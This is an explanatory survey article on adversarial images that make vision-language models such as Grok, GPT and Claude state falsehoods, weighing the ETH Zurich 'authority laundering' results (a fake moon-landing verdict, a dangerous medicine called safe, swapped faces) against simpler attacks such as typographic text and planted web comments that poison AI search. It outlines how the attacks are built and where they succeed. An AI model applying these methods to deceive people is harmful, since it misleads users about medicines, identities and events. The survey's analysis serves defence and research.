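# Adversarial images that make AI models state falsehoods, and what they mean for trust in AI answers

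## How an altered image changes what an AI model says

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that an AI model misreads it or misbehaves, while people still see much the same picture. The usual target today is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all do this. A person who asks one of them what a photograph shows, or whether it is genuine, normally assumes that the model interprets the picture much as they do. With an adversarial image that assumption fails, and the model can give a fluent, confident answer that is false.

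### What sort of falsehood

An altered image can make a model state a falsehood about the world. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) altered a picture so that a model would answer questions as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. An altered image can also make a model say something false about the picture itself. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) got ChatGPT to call a genuine photograph of the Apollo 11 moon landing fake. In other cases, the model describes the picture correctly but slants its interpretation. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hid different alterations in the same stock chart, and the model interpreted the chart as good or bad news depending on the alteration. They required each answer to fit both the picture and the user's question, because a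 user would notice an answer that ignored the picture.

Researchers, including Bailey and colleagues, sometimes write that a model "believes" the falsehood. This is shorthand for saying that the model consistently answers as if the statement were true, and it implies nothing about whether the model has convictions.

Adversarial images differ from both hallucinations and deepfakes. When a model hallucinates, it produces a plausible falsehood that nobody intended, whereas someone makes an adversarial image to cause the error. A deepfake is a synthetic or doctored picture that fools the person who looks at it. In the moon landing case, the person sees a real, almost unaltered photograph, and only the model's answer is false.

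### A short history

Altered images were fooling AI models years before chatbots accepted pictures. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) studied image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. For every picture tested, it reported a barely visible change that made the classifier get the label wrong. It named the altered pictures "adversarial examples" and showed that some of them also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) extended the attack to systems that write captions and answer questions about images. Attacks on modern vision-language models followed in 2023. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could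 change what several open models said about a picture without looking inside those models. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) described how the researchers made the open model OpenFlamingo produce captions they had chosen, including a false one about vaccine side effects. It argued that the people at risk were honest users who come across a stranger's picture. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) showed that pictures can also carry hidden instructions, one of which made a chatbot talk like a pirate for the rest of the conversation.

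### From pixels to answer

To a computer, a photograph of a dog on a beach is a grid of pixels. Each pixel is three numbers between 0 and 255, which give the brightness of red, green and blue. A small picture, 224 pixels on each side, contains 150,528 numbers.

Those numbers go first to the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns a picture into something the language part can use. The encoder outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture inside the model. Similar meanings get similar embeddings. CLIP, a public encoder that many VLMs build on, learned this from pictures paired with captions. Training moved each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other pictures' captions. The embedding of the dog photograph is therefore close to that of "a dog on a beach" and far from that of "a tax form".

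Next the model combines the picture with the user's question, a stage that Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) call fusion in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. Designs vary, and LLaVA, an open VLM used in many of these experiments, has one of the simplest. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, LLaVA multiplies CLIP's output by a matrix to convert it into the kind of numbers the language model uses for words, then joins the result to the embedded text of the question. The language model therefore receives the picture, in effect, as a series of extra words.

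The language part then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the picture, the question and whatever it has written so far. Schlarmann and Hein write the probability of a whole answer y to a picture x as a product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

An early token therefore shapes all the later ones, which is part of why a misled model goes on to elaborate so smoothly.

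The language part receives only the embedding, not the pixels. If the embedding of the dog photograph is close to that of a tax form, the language part will generate text about a tax form, and it has no way to check the embedding against the photograph.

### The perturbation budget

Studies limit how much an attacker may change each pixel value. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is given as a fraction of the maximum brightness, 255. At ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every value in the image, raising some and lowering others.

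Schlarmann and Hein limited the change to each pixel to 1/255 or 4/255 of the full range, and most of the ETH Zurich experiments on commercial models used 8/255, about 3%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit, so their pictures show that an image can carry hidden instructions but give little evidence about whether people would notice them. Even when there is a limit, it only restricts pixel values, and only a test with people can show whether they notice a change of a given size.

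In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) measured how far small changes to a photograph can move its embedding in ImageBind, a public encoder that places pictures, sounds and text in one shared space. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Photographs averaged 0.29 with their correct labels and 0.09 with randomly chosen wrong ones. The researchers then altered the photographs to match the wrong labels. At a budget of 1/255, a single brightness level, the similarity to the wrong label rose to 0.57. At 8/255 it reached 0.92, about three times the average between unaltered photographs and their correct labels.

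### Why small changes add up

The classic explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it is mostly arithmetic. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Write x for the picture, w for the weights and η for the alteration. The unit's output for the altered picture is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η,

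so the alteration contributes w·η. An attacker who knows the weights raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative one by ε. Now all the contributions have the same sign. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, they add up to ε·m·n. The budget does not grow with the size of the picture, but this sum does.

Suppose, for illustration, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, all the weights have size 0.01, and the image is the small photograph with its 150,528 numbers. At ε = 8/255, each number contributes about 0.0003, and together they shift the output by 47. If the attacker instead moved each number up or down at random by the same amount, most contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be around 0.12.

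Random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a classifier still got 51% right. It got none right when the digits had far smaller adversarial changes. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports the same contrast inside CLIP, where weak random noise barely shifts the embedding of a clean image but an adversarial change shifts it a lot.

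The arithmetic is sound for a single unit, but it is much less clear whether it explains a whole network, which stacks many layers with nonlinear steps between them. The linear account assumes that the network behaves almost like one weighted sum near a given picture. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted this assumption, finding that the network's response was less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

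A newer proposal attributes adversarial vulnerability to how networks store concepts. ResNet-18, a standard classifier, distinguishes 1,000 classes using a list of 512 numbers, so the directions that represent the classes must overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and it means that strengthening one concept also slightly affects others. An attacker can therefore add traces of many unrelated concepts that each slightly strengthen the wanted one, which would explain why adversarial changes look like meaningless speckle. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in small artificial networks where they controlled the amount of overlap. An automatic search found alterations that pointed almost exactly in the directions the theory predicted. The share of altered inputs that also fooled a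 second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' internal arrangements became more alike.

They claim that superposition is enough to cause the weakness, but they don't rule out other causes. Their realistic tests used fairly small image classifiers, so applying their explanation to a commercial VLM is still an extrapolation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues for the same cause but concedes that no explanation has yet been widely accepted. The effect itself is not in doubt, because anyone with an open model can reproduce it.

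### How a search finds the alteration

A program works out the 150,528 changes, starting with a score for how far the model is from the result the attacker wants. For every number in the picture, it calculates whether raising that number slightly would make the score better or worse. This list of slopes is called the gradient. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but adjusts the network's weights instead of a picture. The program nudges each number in the helpful direction, pulls back any that has gone over the budget, and then repeats the process with newly calculated slopes.

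An attack is much more likely to succeed if it runs for more rounds. Schlarmann and Hein tried to make OpenFlamingo output an exact caption for 100 photographs at a budget of 1/255. They succeeded with none of the photographs after 10 rounds, 12 after 100, and 83 after 5,000. Making the captions worse, without aiming for specific text, took far fewer rounds. A failed attack may therefore show only that the search stopped too early.

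The type of attack depends on what the score measures. In a perception attack, the search brings the picture's embedding close to that of something else, such as a different person's face. The model then answers honestly about that face. A perception attack can therefore only produce answers that the model would honestly give about some other picture.

An instruction attack uses an image to act on the model like a hidden text instruction. The attacker usually scores candidate images by the model's output. Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried to match an image's embedding to that of a written command. This failed because the vision encoder and the language model's word embeddings come from separately trained systems and do not line up well enough. They then searched for an image that made the model write the command in its first reply and follow it in later ones. The user could read the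 command, so the attack was hardly stealthy. Bailey and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for an image that makes the model answer as it would after reading the instruction as text. They used this method to make a model give the wrong location for the Eiffel Tower.

### Access, transfer and success rates

To calculate slopes, an attacker needs access to the model's internal workings. This is called white-box access, and anyone can get it for an open model by downloading the model. With a commercial model, an attacker normally has only black-box access, which means they can submit pictures and questions and see the answers.

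An attacker who cannot inspect a model can send it many slightly different pictures and watch how its output changes, or make the image on an open model and hope that it works on the closed one. The second method relies on transfer, which means that an image made with one model also works on another that its maker could not inspect. Transfer depends heavily on how closely the two models are related. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues made images on one version of CLIP, all of them worked on ImageBind, which builds on the same design, but only 1% worked on AudioCLIP, which builds on a different version. Images made against both versions of CLIP at once worked on AudioCLIP 90% of the time. So a low transfer rate from one open model is weak evidence that the target is safe, and a high rate between closely related models is weak evidence that an unrelated model is vulnerable.

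Studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own definition of success. These definitions differ a lot. Schlarmann and Hein counted a success only if the exact target caption appeared in the output, while Zhang, Jha and colleagues, in their labelling tests, required only that the wrong label come out nearest. The definition can greatly change the result even within a single experiment. Xu and colleagues tried to plant five sentences in a captioning system, using 1,000 photographs for each. When success meant that one of the system's five top-ranked captions roughly resembled the planted sentence, 99.65% of attempts succeeded. When they counted exact matches, the top caption was word for word the planted one in more than half of the photographs for only three of the five sentences.

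## The case that altered images are already a practical way to mislead

Researchers disagree about how much altered images matter outside the laboratory. The most worried think these images already let people with modest skills mislead the public. Zhang and colleagues, the ETH Zurich group that got ChatGPT to call the moon landing photograph fake, argue this most directly. They call the danger AI authority laundering, in which someone passes off a falsehood as the judgment of an AI that people trust.

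The argument is that people ask AI models to check pictures and assume that the model sees what they see. When an alteration makes that assumption false, they still take the answer as a judgment of the picture they see.

If an altered image makes a model misread the image, training the model to be honest does not remove the problem, because the model will still report what it misread. Much of the work on misbehaving chatbots deals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, or with prompt injections, which are commands hidden in material the model reads. Both make the model do something its developers tried to prevent, whereas a model that honestly describes an altered image is doing what they wanted with misleading input.

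### Who asks AI to check pictures

The first premise is easiest to check on the social network X, where anyone can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and get a public reply. *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), a working paper by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on X.

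Other samples give a higher share. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sorted 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 by purpose and found that 17.8% of the prompts asked Grok to verify something. The sample covered all languages and only the first three months after the launch, so the two figures don't conflict.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. Of those that Grok answered, about 90% concerned the truth of a claim and only 5% the authenticity of an image or video. The 5% is probably an underestimate, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "is this correct" but not "is this real", a natural question about a photograph. Even 5% of the 1.67 million requests would be more than 80,000 in eight months, in one language on one network. An altered picture can also mislead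 a model that is checking a claim, for example when someone posts a photograph of a medicine and says that it is safe.

There is also some evidence that AI answers influence what people believe. In an experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand with 1,592 Americans, reading an AI fact-check shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. The experiment did not involve altered images, so it doesn't show that people would believe a false answer about a picture they can see. People who ask a bot about a post often have little else to check it against. Wack and Warren found that 84% of the posts people asked Grok about never received a Community Note, the crowd-written correction that X can attach to a post. When X did display a note, it typically appeared about seven hours after the first question to Grok, which usually replied within a minute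 or so.

### Swapping one picture for another

The researchers use a perception attack, which starts with a source (the picture people will see) and a target (what the model should receive instead). The target can be another picture or a phrase.

The altered image has to transfer to models such as ChatGPT and Grok, so the search runs on several public encoders at once. If f₁ to fₖ are the encoders, t is the target and x is the altered picture, the program looks for the x that makes

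sim(f₁(x), f₁(t)) + … + sim(fₖ(x), fₖ(t))

as large as possible, while every pixel value stays within the budget ε of the source. Here sim is cosine similarity. An alteration that exploits an oddity of one encoder adds little to the sum, so the search favours alterations that move all the encoders in the same direction. These are also the likeliest to move an encoder that the attacker has never seen.

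Zhang and colleagues stress that their method needed only techniques about ten years old, and they treat their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could do. Someone who put more work into the images or used a newer method should do at least as well.

The researchers also suggest why images made on public encoders work on commercial models. In one experiment, they started the search from a random image and aimed for the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and legible scraps of the words. When they gave it to Grok and asked for a new image based on it, Grok drew Musk smoking. They conclude that the alterations carry meaning that other models also pick up, and expect the attack to work on any model whose vision resembles CLIP's closely enough. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only what the search produces when it does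 not have to stay close to a photograph. It is less clear how much of that meaning survives in a small change to a real photograph, and outsiders do not know how closely the encoders inside commercial models resemble CLIP.

### The perception oracle

To plan an attack, the researchers first set aside how the pixels would be changed and imagine a "perception oracle", an idealised tool that lets an attacker replace the picture a model receives with any other picture while people still see the original. The attacker cannot change anything else, including the model's knowledge, training and honesty, so they have to find a target about which an honest answer causes harm.

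An attacker can easily make a model call a dangerous medicine safe by altering a picture of it so that people still see the dangerous medicine but the model identifies a safe one. Convincing people that Elon Musk has died is harder, because a picture of Musk alone gives an honest model no reason to say he is dead.

The paper's solution is to put the news of the death where only people will read it. The posted picture has a headline reporting that a billionaire has died, but the alteration makes the model receive a picture of Musk. When someone asks, "Who is this?", the model names Elon Musk, which is correct for the picture it received. The reader combines the name with the headline and concludes that Musk is dead, although the model never said so.

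This example shows the method's limit. A perception attack makes the model answer honestly about the target, so whether the answer suggests anything more depends on what the reader already sees and on the wording of the question. "Who is this?" fits both the headline and the face, but "What does this headline say?" fits only the headline. On a public network, the attacker can also post the question, but a reader may ask a different one underneath.

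The real attack is also weaker than the oracle. Some pairs of source and target work much better than others, and Zhang and colleagues chose theirs by hand, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on random pictures. An attacker would choose carefully too, so this matters less for judging the danger than it would for a survey of how robust models are in general.

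### Eight photographs of real events

In one test, the researchers took eight photographs of well-documented historical events and altered each one to match the phrase "fake news", at a budget of 8/255. The photographs showed the moon landing, the September 11 attacks, the atomic bombings of Japan, the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, Japan's surrender in 1945, the state funeral of Shinzo Abe and the attempt on Donald Trump's life at a rally in 2024. The researchers asked six models to verify each photograph, and repeated every question five times because a model's answers can vary. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the answers.

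| Model | "Fake" verdicts out of 40 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 40 | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 39 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27 | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 19 | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 37.5% |

Altogether the models called the photographs fake in 167 of 240 answers. For seven of the eight photographs, every model did so at least once. Claude's 15 false verdicts were therefore spread over at least seven photographs, which means that its answers about the same photograph often differed. A user who asked it the same question twice could easily have been told that a picture was genuine and then that it was fake.

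Forty answers per model is a small sample. If all forty were independent, Claude's 15 would be consistent with a true rate of about 24% to 53%. But the answers concern only eight pictures, so they aren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger. With a sample this small, the difference between Claude and Qwen could easily be due to chance, while the difference between Claude and Grok is too large for that. The paper says that every model except Claude was fooled in the majority of cases, but Qwen was fooled in only 19 out of 40.

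The 100% also needs a caveat, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview, which is Google's image generator. For the tests with medicines and faces, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model that was among the hardest to fool. Grok's 97.5% is therefore the best evidence on a chatbot that people use to check pictures.

### What the history test left out

These photographs had been tampered with, so a model that notices odd speckle and says the image looks manipulated is partly right, but the test may count its answer as a success for the attacker. The paper's main text defines success as calling the *event* fake, but the caption to the results refers to calling the *image* fake. That difference matters a great deal to a user who asks about Auschwitz. In the September 11 case, at least, the researchers report that ChatGPT called the event itself fake.

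The paper does not report two simple controls that would have helped in this test. The first is to ask the same questions about the unaltered photographs, to find out how often the models call them fake anyway. The second is to add random noise of the same size, or an alteration aimed at some harmless phrase. If the models still answered "fake" after these changes, the signs of tampering would be the cause, and the phrase "fake news" would have little to do with it. The paper does report unaltered comparisons elsewhere, for instance in its tests of shopping advice.

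*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) suggests what the first control would have found. It asked seven vision-language models to judge 100 images, including 21 authentic photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick called none of the 21 fake. Gemini, Qwen and Nemotron each called one fake and GPT called two, but GLM-5.2 called all of them fake. So most of these model families seldom reject a genuine photograph, but GLM-5.2's results show that we can't assume this of every model. The comparison is rough because the photographs were selfies, portraits and everyday scenes, the question was worded differently, and Grok was not tested. Famous historical pictures should be easier, since they almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training data.

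A count of mistakes made without any attack supports the same conclusion. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about circulating claims and recorded 39 major errors in five months. In many cases, the model accepted a fake or mislabelled picture or video. Only two errors were cases of a model calling genuine footage AI-generated, and both concerned the same clip of a market fire. This is weaker evidence, because fact-checkers mostly look into false claims and so rarely had a chance to see a model reject something true.

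The second control matters more, and the outside evidence on it is mixed. Llama 4 Maverick was tested in both studies. Deshmukh and colleagues found that it recognised only 13 of 79 fakes, yet in the other study it called the altered historical photographs fake in 27 of 40 answers. A model that misses so many fakes would be unlikely to notice the speckle that often, which suggests that the target phrase caused many of those answers. But deepfakes and adversarial alterations leave different traces, and in a separate test Zhang and colleagues found that models could pick out the altered version when asked which of two pictures had been manipulated.

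The "Elon Musk is smoking" image contained legible pieces of its target phrase, and an alteration aimed at "fake news" might also leave faint traces of those words. The model would then be reacting to something like a label stuck on the photograph. A user would still get a false answer, but this would be a different weakness from mistaking one scene for another.

### Medicines and mushrooms

The cases about health are free of this difficulty. A model that notices tampering has no reason to call a dangerous drug safe.

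Roaccutane is an acne medicine that pregnant women must not take because it can cause severe birth defects. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of it to match Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women, and ChatGPT said it was safe to take during pregnancy. They then asked six models the question five times each. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Roaccutane and warned against it. The other five (Grok, Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen) gave the dangerous answer every time.

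They also reversed the trick. Tylenol is a common painkiller that doctors generally consider safe in pregnancy. When they altered its picture to match Roaccutane's, Grok warned of severe harm to the baby. The warning would have been true of Roaccutane. To a reader who had come across the conspiracy theory that Tylenol causes autism, the warning would have looked like independent support.

Both pictures needed a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one, so the changes are not tiny. The 25 wrong answers about Roaccutane all concern one picture. They show that the effect is stable and reaches models from five companies, but not how often the attack would work with other medicines.

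The food examples took place on X itself. In one, a post recommends foraged mushrooms for soup and shows a death cap, the species behind most fatal mushroom poisonings. The researchers had altered the picture to match an edible oyster mushroom. When another user asked Grok to confirm the advice, it did. In the other, the researchers altered a picture of a pufferfish to match a rockfish, and Grok endorsed it and gave a recipe. Each is a single demonstration, and the paper doesn't report how Grok responded to the unaltered photographs. This omission weakens the mushroom example more than the medicine one, because a chatbot can misidentify a wild mushroom even in an unaltered photograph.

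### Ninety swapped faces

The paper's most systematic evidence on falsehoods is its test of mistaken identity. The researchers took photographs of ten public figures, among them Donald Trump, Taylor Swift, Jackie Chan and Shah Rukh Khan, and altered each one to match each of the other nine people, producing 90 images. They then asked four models who was in each picture. They left out Claude and GPT because those two declined to identify people.

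| Model | Named the person the attacker chose (out of 90) | Failed to name the real person (out of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 49 (54%) | 86 (96%) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 44 (49%) | 79 (88%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32 (36%) | 86 (96%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 (22%) | 76 (84%) |

The first column is the stronger evidence. Random noise might stop a model from recognising Jackie Chan, but it is unlikely to make the model answer "Taylor Swift" just when the attacker has picked her. When a model names the chosen person in a quarter or half of attempts, the alteration must be causing that answer.

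The second column is harder to interpret. It includes every answer that failed to give the right name, and the paper doesn't say how often the models recognised the same ten people in unaltered photographs, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with the attack. The two columns also mean different things for a person's reputation. Gemini missed the real person in 76 of the 90 images but named the attacker's choice in only 20, so in most cases the attack hid someone without implicating anyone in particular.

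The success rate depended on who was swapped for whom. It was higher for swaps between people of the same gender, and lowest, at 23%, for turning a man into a woman. Average success rates never exceeded 29% for swaps involving Black celebrities, but reached 62% for swaps among white or among South Asian celebrities. Each of these ethnic groups included only two or three people, so differences in pose or lighting could explain much of the variation, and the researchers call the findings preliminary.

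The paper's abstract gives success rates of 22% to 100% across six models. The 22% is Gemini's score in this test, while the 100% comes from a test of content filters. Because the range mixes different tasks, it does not measure how likely an altered picture is to make a model state a falsehood.

### Text in the picture

Prominent text in an image makes the attack harder. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because current models are good at reading. The medicine boxes needed the larger budget because of their text, and even then the models often repeated it in their answers.

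The text in a news article can help models resist an altered photograph, but this protection can fail when the attacker alters the whole page. The researchers took a screenshot of a report about a man's arrest for drug dealing and tried to make models say that it was about Elon Musk. When they altered only the photograph, the attack failed on every model. When they altered the whole screenshot, Grok 4.2 and Qwen named Musk in all five attempts. Claude and GPT declined to identify anyone. Gemini and Llama didn't name Musk, but they didn't recognise the real man either.

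A second article reported the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki and gave his name in the headline, but this protected only Llama. The other five models named Musk every time, including Claude and GPT, which had refused in the drug case. The researchers suggest that those two had refused because the subject was criminal. Whatever the reason, a policy of not identifying people did not reliably block the attack.

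The wording of the question also mattered. When someone asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline correctly, looked up the article and gave the right name. So the text was still readable after the alteration, but the model used it only when the question was about the text.

This limits the attack in practice, because much of what people want checked on social media is headlines, screenshots and captioned pictures. The attack is easier with a photograph that has no text, such as one of a face, a mushroom or a historical event.

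### From a demonstration to a practical danger

The claim that the attack is practical rests on its few requirements as well as its success rates. The attack needs no access to the target model and works with public encoders and well-known methods. An attacker can also test images privately and post only those that work, so a success rate of 22% per image gives developers little reassurance. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues argue that even a model that resisted 95% of attempts would offer limited protection.

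Altered images can also change the shopping advice that models give. In one test, every model switched its recommendation from a $440 watch to a $50 one after researchers altered the cheaper watch's picture to match a Rolex.

The researchers reported their findings to xAI, the company that runs Grok, on February 3, 2026, and offered to wait two months before publishing. They say they received no response, though xAI may have looked into the problem anyway. The models tested all date from spring 2026 or earlier, so their successors may behave differently.

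The case is weakest on what happens after the false answer. The paper shows that an attacker can get one, but it describes attacks in the wild as something that might begin and doesn't report finding any. It also didn't test whether people who saw the altered pictures believed the answers. On X, Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so a false answer will normally reach only the person who asked and a few others. Someone who wanted more people to see it would have to spread it themselves, for instance by posting a screenshot. But a false answer could still harm the woman who asks whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, even if nobody else sees it.

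## The case that simpler deceptions matter more

Sceptics can accept every result in the ETH Zurich study and still think that altered images are a minor danger. Most ways to spread a falsehood are easier than searching for the right change to an image's 150,528 pixel values. Chatbots also misjudge many pictures without any attacker. And some researchers doubt that false content of any kind changes many minds.

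### Attackers choose what is cheap

The argument that attackers have simpler methods is older than chatbots that read pictures. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues asked when a real attacker would need a change too small to see. Researchers often justified their work by describing an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign down instead, and that the car has to cope with fallen signs anyway. They also questioned the rule that the attacker must stay close to a given picture. In most real settings nobody has the original to compare with, so the attacker can use any picture that doesn't look suspicious. They searched earlier work for a convincing case that required an indistinguishable change and did not find one.

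Catherine Olsson argued in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) that adversarial examples are worth studying even if no attacker ever uses them, because they expose something researchers don't understand about neural networks. Researchers who claim that they threaten security need to show more, including who the attacker is, what they want and what else they could do to get it.

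*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, includes a case study of a commercial system that detects phishing sites by their appearance. Criminals build these sites to imitate a company's own and steal passwords. The criminals who gave the system trouble used simple tricks, such as blurring, cropping or covering the company's logo.

These criticisms only partly apply to the ETH Zurich attack. The attacker must keep a particular picture recognisable, because the trick depends on people seeing the real moon landing. But the change can be visible as long as it doesn't make people suspicious, and they are used to seeing grainy and badly compressed photographs.

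### False captions and planted words

A false caption on a real photograph or video is probably the easiest visual deception. It takes seconds to write, and an AI model may repeat the false story even if nobody has attacked the model. In 2025 Full Fact took screenshots from misleading videos it had already checked and searched for them with Google Lens, which finds information about a picture. According to PA News, the AI summaries above the results contained false or misleading information about some of the videos, including ones that supposedly showed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the Air India crash of June 2025.

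Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated material now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checks. Roughly three quarters of its work therefore still concerns falsehoods that people spread by other means. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so these shares are a rough guide to what circulates, but they suggest that older methods still work.

An attacker who wants to mislead the model itself can put words in the picture, which researchers call a typographic attack. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a street scene with people crossing the road. When asked what the car should do, the model should answer "slow down", but it answers "proceed" if that word appears in the picture.

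They first tested how much the choice of words matters, using 100 questions about pictures that the open model LLaVA had answered correctly. An attack succeeded if the model gave the planted words as its answer. Attacks worked best with words that plausibly answered the question and suited the scene, and worst with words that did neither. The researchers then built a system in which a language model picks the words and an image generator draws them into the scene as if they belonged there. They also printed the words, placed them in real surroundings and took new photographs. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, still gave wrong answers.

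Cao and colleagues present this as the more realistic threat. They remark in their introduction that noise-like alterations "are rare in the real world", but they don't base this on a survey. Their method has a weakness, since anyone who looks at the picture can read the planted words. The words must also look natural, which limits what an attacker can write and where.

Still, misleading text placed in an image may be harder to defend against than altered pixels. The reading skills that seem to help models resist altered pixels could make typographic attacks more effective, because these attacks work only if the model can read the text. GPT-4o is now an old model, though, and newer ones may be better at distinguishing the text on a sign from what the scene shows.

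### Pages planted for AI search

Many AI models search the web before they answer, so an attacker can mislead them without an image by planting text where they will find it. The most careful study of this is Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov's *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). The three work at Cornell Tech and have no connection with the ETH Zurich study. They examined deep-research agents, which are AI systems that run many web searches and write a report with sources.

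The researchers found that the agent's many searches keep returning the same pages, so a single bad page is less likely to be lost among good ones than one might expect. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics, and between 17% and 23% of the addresses that three open agents retrieved led to material written or uploaded by users, on sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on one topic. An attacker can therefore add a comment to a popular page and reach people who ask quite different questions.

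In one example, the researchers added a 12-word recommendation for Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, to the search result for a Reddit discussion of food in Austin. The agent called the restaurant "highly recommended" in its report and cited Reddit.

The chance that a report names the planted restaurant or product has two parts. If E means that the agent receives the altered text and M that its report mentions the planted name, then

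Pr(M) = Pr(E) · Pr(M | E).

When one page was altered, with as few as 13 words added, the agents received the added text in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the setting. When they received it, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the planted name. The paper's abstract presents the second range as a share of all reports, but the body makes clear that it applies only when the agent has received the text. Multiplying the two ranges gives an overall rate between about 22% and 39%, which is still high for a single comment.

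Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov intercepted the agents' search results and inserted false text there instead of posting it on the live web. They therefore didn't test whether a moderator would have deleted the comment or whether the search engine's short extract would have included it. Because the attack relied on interception, they could not run it on the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google. The attack also worked less often on a more serious topic. When they asked 460 risky questions about dietary supplements, one altered page got the agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

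For *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, the site's AI search tool, 10,000 questions three times each. The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and that replied directly to the original post. A new comment far down a discussion would therefore have a poor chance of being used there, although other AI search tools may choose differently.

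Real attackers already use planted text, unlike altered images. In a campaign known as Dark Sourcery, scammers planted fake customer-service numbers for AI tools to find. Globes (2026) reported in *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* that three Israeli security researchers detected active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. A customer who asks an AI tool how to cancel a flight gets a number that looks genuine. The person who answers offers to help, then charges far more than the airline would.

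Globes does not report how many victims there were. The answers vary from one attempt to the next, so OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible", although the researchers had documented active scams. Gizmodo's quick tests also failed to reproduce an earlier finding by the security company Aurascape, which had got fake numbers from Perplexity and Google.

Google told the Israeli researchers that its reward programme for security flaws did not cover misleading AI answers. However, the company had extended its spam policies in May to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (Ticong, 2026).

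Pranksters have planted text too, and got an AI system to falsely report a death without an altered picture like the one the ETH Zurich group used for Elon Musk. The AdNews article *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* describes how a burst of coordinated posts briefly made DuckDuckGo's AI summary report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. One post said he had caught it from a bite by the vice president, who had died aged 205.

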